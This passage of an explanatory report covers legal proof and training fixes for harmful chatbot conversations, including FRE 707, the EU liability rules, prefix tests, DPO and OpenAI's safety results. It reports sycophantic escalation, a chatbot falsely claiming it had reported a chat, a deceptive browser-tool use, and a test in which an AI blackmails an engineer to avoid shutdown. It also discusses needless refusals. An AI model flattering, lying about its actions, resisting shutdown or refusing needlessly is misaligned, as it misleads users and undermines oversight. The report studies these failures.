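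Rule 707 is not in force as of December 2026. The federal advisory committee decided in May not to advance it, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Furman (2026). The committee's new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. That draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials are now slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if adopted, the rule would apply only in federal courts, so it would not cover the coordinated cases in California.

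The note to the new draft is still a useful checklist. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the other side has access to it.

| Method | Known error rate | Repeatability | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | An interval for chance variation, but none for differences between the replay and the original chat | Good if the original model and settings are available | The model, system prompt, memory and every replay |
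| Judge naming a turn | At best 52% correct on short failed agent runs and 39% on long ones; unknown for harmful chats | Several runs can show how much the answer varies | The model version, prompt and all answers |
| Human annotation | Agreement varies from a kappa of .93 to below zero, depending on the label | New annotators can use the same codebook | The transcript, codebook and labels from before any discussion |

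AI judges often name the wrong step, so a court would have good reason to exclude an AI judge's opinion that A3 was the decisive turn. An expert could still use an AI judge to find messages for people to read and label. Human annotation is more reliable for explicit content, such as whether a reply discouraged self-harm, than for grandiose praise.

An expert can defend resampling more easily by claiming only what it measured. The expert could testify that the letter appeared in 85 of 100 continuations that kept A3 and in 40 of 100 that redrew it, then explain how the simulated user worked. Testimony that A3 caused the user to lose their job would go well beyond this experiment.

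Access to the original model is likely to be the hardest condition to meet, because often only the company can run it. If the company offers replays as evidence, the plaintiff's expert should be able to rerun them. Both sides should also disclose unfavourable replays, since anyone who tries enough edits can find one that seems to prevent the harm.

### Disclosure and proof in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the versions of ChatGPT in the 2025 cases would fall under the older rules. The directive concerns defective products, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

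In an EU court, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. US plaintiffs can usually demand more documents and don't have to present evidence first. But if a company doesn't disclose what an EU court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective, whereas a US judge would choose among possible penalties. An EU court can also require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a log of 20,000 messages. The company can in turn ask the court to make the claimant disclose evidence, such as the rest of a partly quoted chat.

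The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

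The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might replay the conversation with sober replies to a simulated user and argue that the outcome would have been the same. The claimant's expert should then check whether the simulated user behaved like the real one. If the injured user was partly at fault, the court can reduce the compensation. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person, so in a case like that of Suzanne Adams, the company could not use her son's role in killing her to reduce what it owed.

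## Using the located turn to correct training

A lawsuit may compensate one user, but the developer still has to stop the model from making the same mistake with others. The developer can use the conversation up to the located turn to test new models, and a better reply at that turn as training material. Alternatively, the developer can limit activations while the model runs, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

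### Turning the prefix into a test

Programmers use regression tests to check that an old fault hasn't come back. The developer can do the same with the invented conversation by giving a new model everything before A3, drawing 100 replies and counting how many call the theory revolutionary. The old model did so 40 times. If the new model does so 4 times, that is a clear improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10% for its true rate. Even if the count is zero, the true rate could be almost 4%.

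The test's value depends on choosing the right turn. *Turnback* describes a shop's support chatbot that told a customer at turn 3 that an item was in stock, without checking, in a conversation that failed at turn 14. Its developer had been writing tests for the ends of such conversations, which checked only how the chatbot handled a promise it should not have made. The developer had also tried replaying conversations with a simulated customer, but the customer was so cooperative that rewriting almost any early turn seemed to fix the problem. A prefix test avoids this because it scores only the next reply.

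OpenAI runs prefix tests on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a misbehaviour's rate later changed by at least half, the method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. But the forecast for one deceptive use of a browser tool was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. A developer should therefore run the old model on the prefix too, because if it no longer makes its old mistake, a pass by the new model is little evidence that training fixed the problem.

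Random prefixes also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered fewer than 5% of those badly, the failure would fall below that limit. A located prefix tests such a failure directly, though it can't show how common it is.

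### From a prefix to a training pair

For training, the developer pairs the original A3 with a better reply to the same prefix. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prefix, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ is the original. The model in training gives a reply probability π, a frozen copy from before training gives it probability π_ref, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

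Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the better reply by 4 and lowers the log-probability of the original reply by 6. The bracket is then 4 − (−6) = 10, and the loss falls to 0.31.

This loss counts only the words in the two versions of A3, because the prefix is just input. It depends only on how likely the two versions are relative to each other, so training can make the better reply less likely too, provided the original's probability falls further. The regression test will show what the model writes instead.

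A pair can also consist of two whole conversations, one that ended with the letter and one that didn't. Each logarithm then becomes a sum over all the assistant turns, and any opening turns the conversations share cancel out. If the conversations differ from the start, training makes the sober explanation in A1 less likely along with A3, because it appeared in the bad conversation.

Training on whole conversations has the advantage that the developer doesn't need to locate the right turn. Training on a turn-level pair favours whichever reply someone judged better, even if that reply would have led to the letter by another route, so it is worth testing the reply by edited replay before training on it.

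### Giving each turn its share of the credit

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Deciding how much each reply contributed is called credit assignment. The usual measure is the advantage:

advantage of a reply = expected reward with that reply − expected reward before it

Suppose the reward is 1 if no letter appears and 0 if it does. In the resampling example, the chance of avoiding the letter was 60% before A3 and 15% after it, so A3 has an advantage of −0.45. This is the 45-point rise from resampling with its sign reversed. With a single reward for the whole conversation, the recorded run scores 0 where the model would average 0.80, and every reply gets the same −0.80:

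| Credit | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Whole conversation | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The second row gives A1 less credit than it deserves, but this error averages out over many conversations because sober explanations like it also occur in conversations that end well. Assigning credit turn by turn requires fewer conversations but many continuations from each turn.

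Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a way to avoid the continuations. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier version. If training reaches the best possible result under that penalty, then

A(s, a) = β × log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

where a is the next token, s is everything before it, π* is the trained model and π_ref is the earlier version. A token's advantage therefore depends on how much more likely training made it. Oh and colleagues call this the "progress advantage" and combine it over tokens to score a step. DPO treats the same log-ratio as a reward. That interpretation fails when a user or a tool can respond unpredictably, but Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio still equals the advantage.

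Oh and colleagues used the score to pick the best of eight attempts at agent tasks. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attempts they picked using Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for all attempts. On the long Who&When runs, naming the step with the lowest score was almost as accurate as using a model trained for that job. They did not train a model with these scores, and they tested only tasks with a checkable outcome.

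The score can be misleading in harmful chats because it reflects whatever the earlier training rewarded. If that training rewarded flattery, the word "revolutionary" could receive a positive score. Before relying on the score, a developer would have to check that it is low for replies already known to be harmful.

### Three turns, three lessons

The choice of turn also determines what the model learns:

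| Turn | Better reply | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (onset) | Assess the idea without praising it | Less early praise |
| A3 (pivotal) | Explain what the theory would have to show before anyone could call it important | Less escalation |
| A5 (repair point) | Withdraw the earlier claims and state that there is nothing to report | Recovery after an error |

A model trained only at A2 may avoid the problem entirely, but it isn't trained to recover if the problem does occur. A model trained only at A5 may still flatter the user for days before it corrects itself. A3 had the largest effect in this conversation, but training there doesn't help with conversations that reach the same point by small steps. Training on all three turns seems sensible, although nobody has compared these choices on harmful chats.

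The three turns also differ in where the better reply can come from. At A3, 60 of the 100 redraws didn't call the theory revolutionary, so the developer can choose a good one from those. At A5, nearly every redraw is as bad as the original, so a person or another model has to write the better reply.

### Whether a narrow fix carries over

A model may learn to give the right reply to one prefix and little else. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The dilemmas were not long chats or failed tasks.

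Training on about 10,000 test-like scenarios in which the model did not misbehave lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves the test result while leaving most of the problem in place.

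In another set of training conversations, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on this set produced the same result on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in an older version of the audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its published principles.

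For the invented conversation, the equivalent might be a user asking how to respond to a friend's grand theory, and a reply explaining why honest doubt is kinder than praise. A narrow fix can still be appropriate when the fault itself is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for something like a specific trick that defeats the model's safeguards. ChatGPT's false statement to Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI may be another narrow fault.

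Broad training doesn't always carry over either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and one trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored roughly the same on realistic chat and agent tests. But *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's intended principles can change what it learns from later examples.

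The developer therefore needs test conversations that were not used in training, and should hold out all of a person's messages rather than single ones. The prefix of A5 contains the prefix of A3, so training on one and testing on the other would reveal little. The held-out set should include other kinds of delusion and much longer chats, because a model may score well on familiar material by learning shortcuts, as some judges did from labels. Some tests should also continue for many turns, since a model that passes at A3 may escalate at A7.

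### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons at length before answering, a response that didn't involve retraining.

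In October 2025, OpenAI reported the results of new training. More than 170 clinicians had contributed by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. The latest models stayed above 95% reliability on long conversations chosen because they were likely to produce failures. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply. If each of 20 replies independently had a 95% chance of being good, all 20 would be good in only 36% of conversations.

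In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automatic grader rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o instead, found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models may depend on whose judgment the grader follows.

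Within weeks, scores fell slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from 94.4% for its predecessor, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. Early measurements in real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health, but with low statistical confidence. The decline in test scores is a good reason to keep running old tests on every new model.

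The addendum also says that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. So they mainly test whether a model recovers, as at A5, and not whether it would have started the trouble itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests of both, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes and a grader scores every reply. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well on these tests as GPT-5.3 Instant.

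Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new training and other updates had improved safe replies in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40 to 60% or from 60 to 90%. For risks that build up across separate chats, OpenAI added short notes about earlier warning signs, which it gives the model only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

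In September, OpenAI released a public test, built with more than 80 mental health experts, that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Outside checks matter because OpenAI ran the earlier tests itself. In October, the group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for long conversations, because those came from different tests.

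### Consent to train on harmful chats

For their prefix tests, Williams and colleagues used only chats from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. A general setting is weak consent for using a chat written during a delusion, since the person may have chosen it long before or been too ill to reconsider it. It would be better to ask for consent again after the person has recovered.

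Permission for one use also shouldn't count as permission for another. Brooks let Steven Adler analyse his transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks had also tried to report the conversation so that OpenAI could fix ChatGPT for other users. He might well agree to training, but the developer would still have to ask. If he later changed his mind, the developer could easily delete a test prefix, but removing the conversation's influence from a trained model would be much harder.

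An invented conversation with the same structure would protect the user's privacy better than the real one. The developer can check whether it is a fair substitute by running the old model on it. If the old model calls the theory revolutionary in about 40% of replies to the real prefix but in 5% of replies to the invented one, the rewriting has removed something important.

### Over-correction

If every training pair favours doubt over praise, the model may learn to doubt everything. Some pairs should start from a sound idea, with warm encouragement as the better reply and needless suspicion as the worse one. Others should start from an ordinary request that the model ought to answer without a warning or a referral to a crisis line.

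Even a low rate of needless caution would affect many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or 700 of every million users. A correction that caused needless refusals for 1% of the others would affect about 10,000 people per million, 14 times the number who show those signs.

OpenAI checked for this when it introduced its notes about earlier warning signs, and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred in everyday chats. But preference is a poor guide when the fault is flattery, because users may prefer the flattering reply. A developer correcting A3 should also ask subject experts to rate the model's replies to both sound and worthless theories, to check that it still distinguishes between them.
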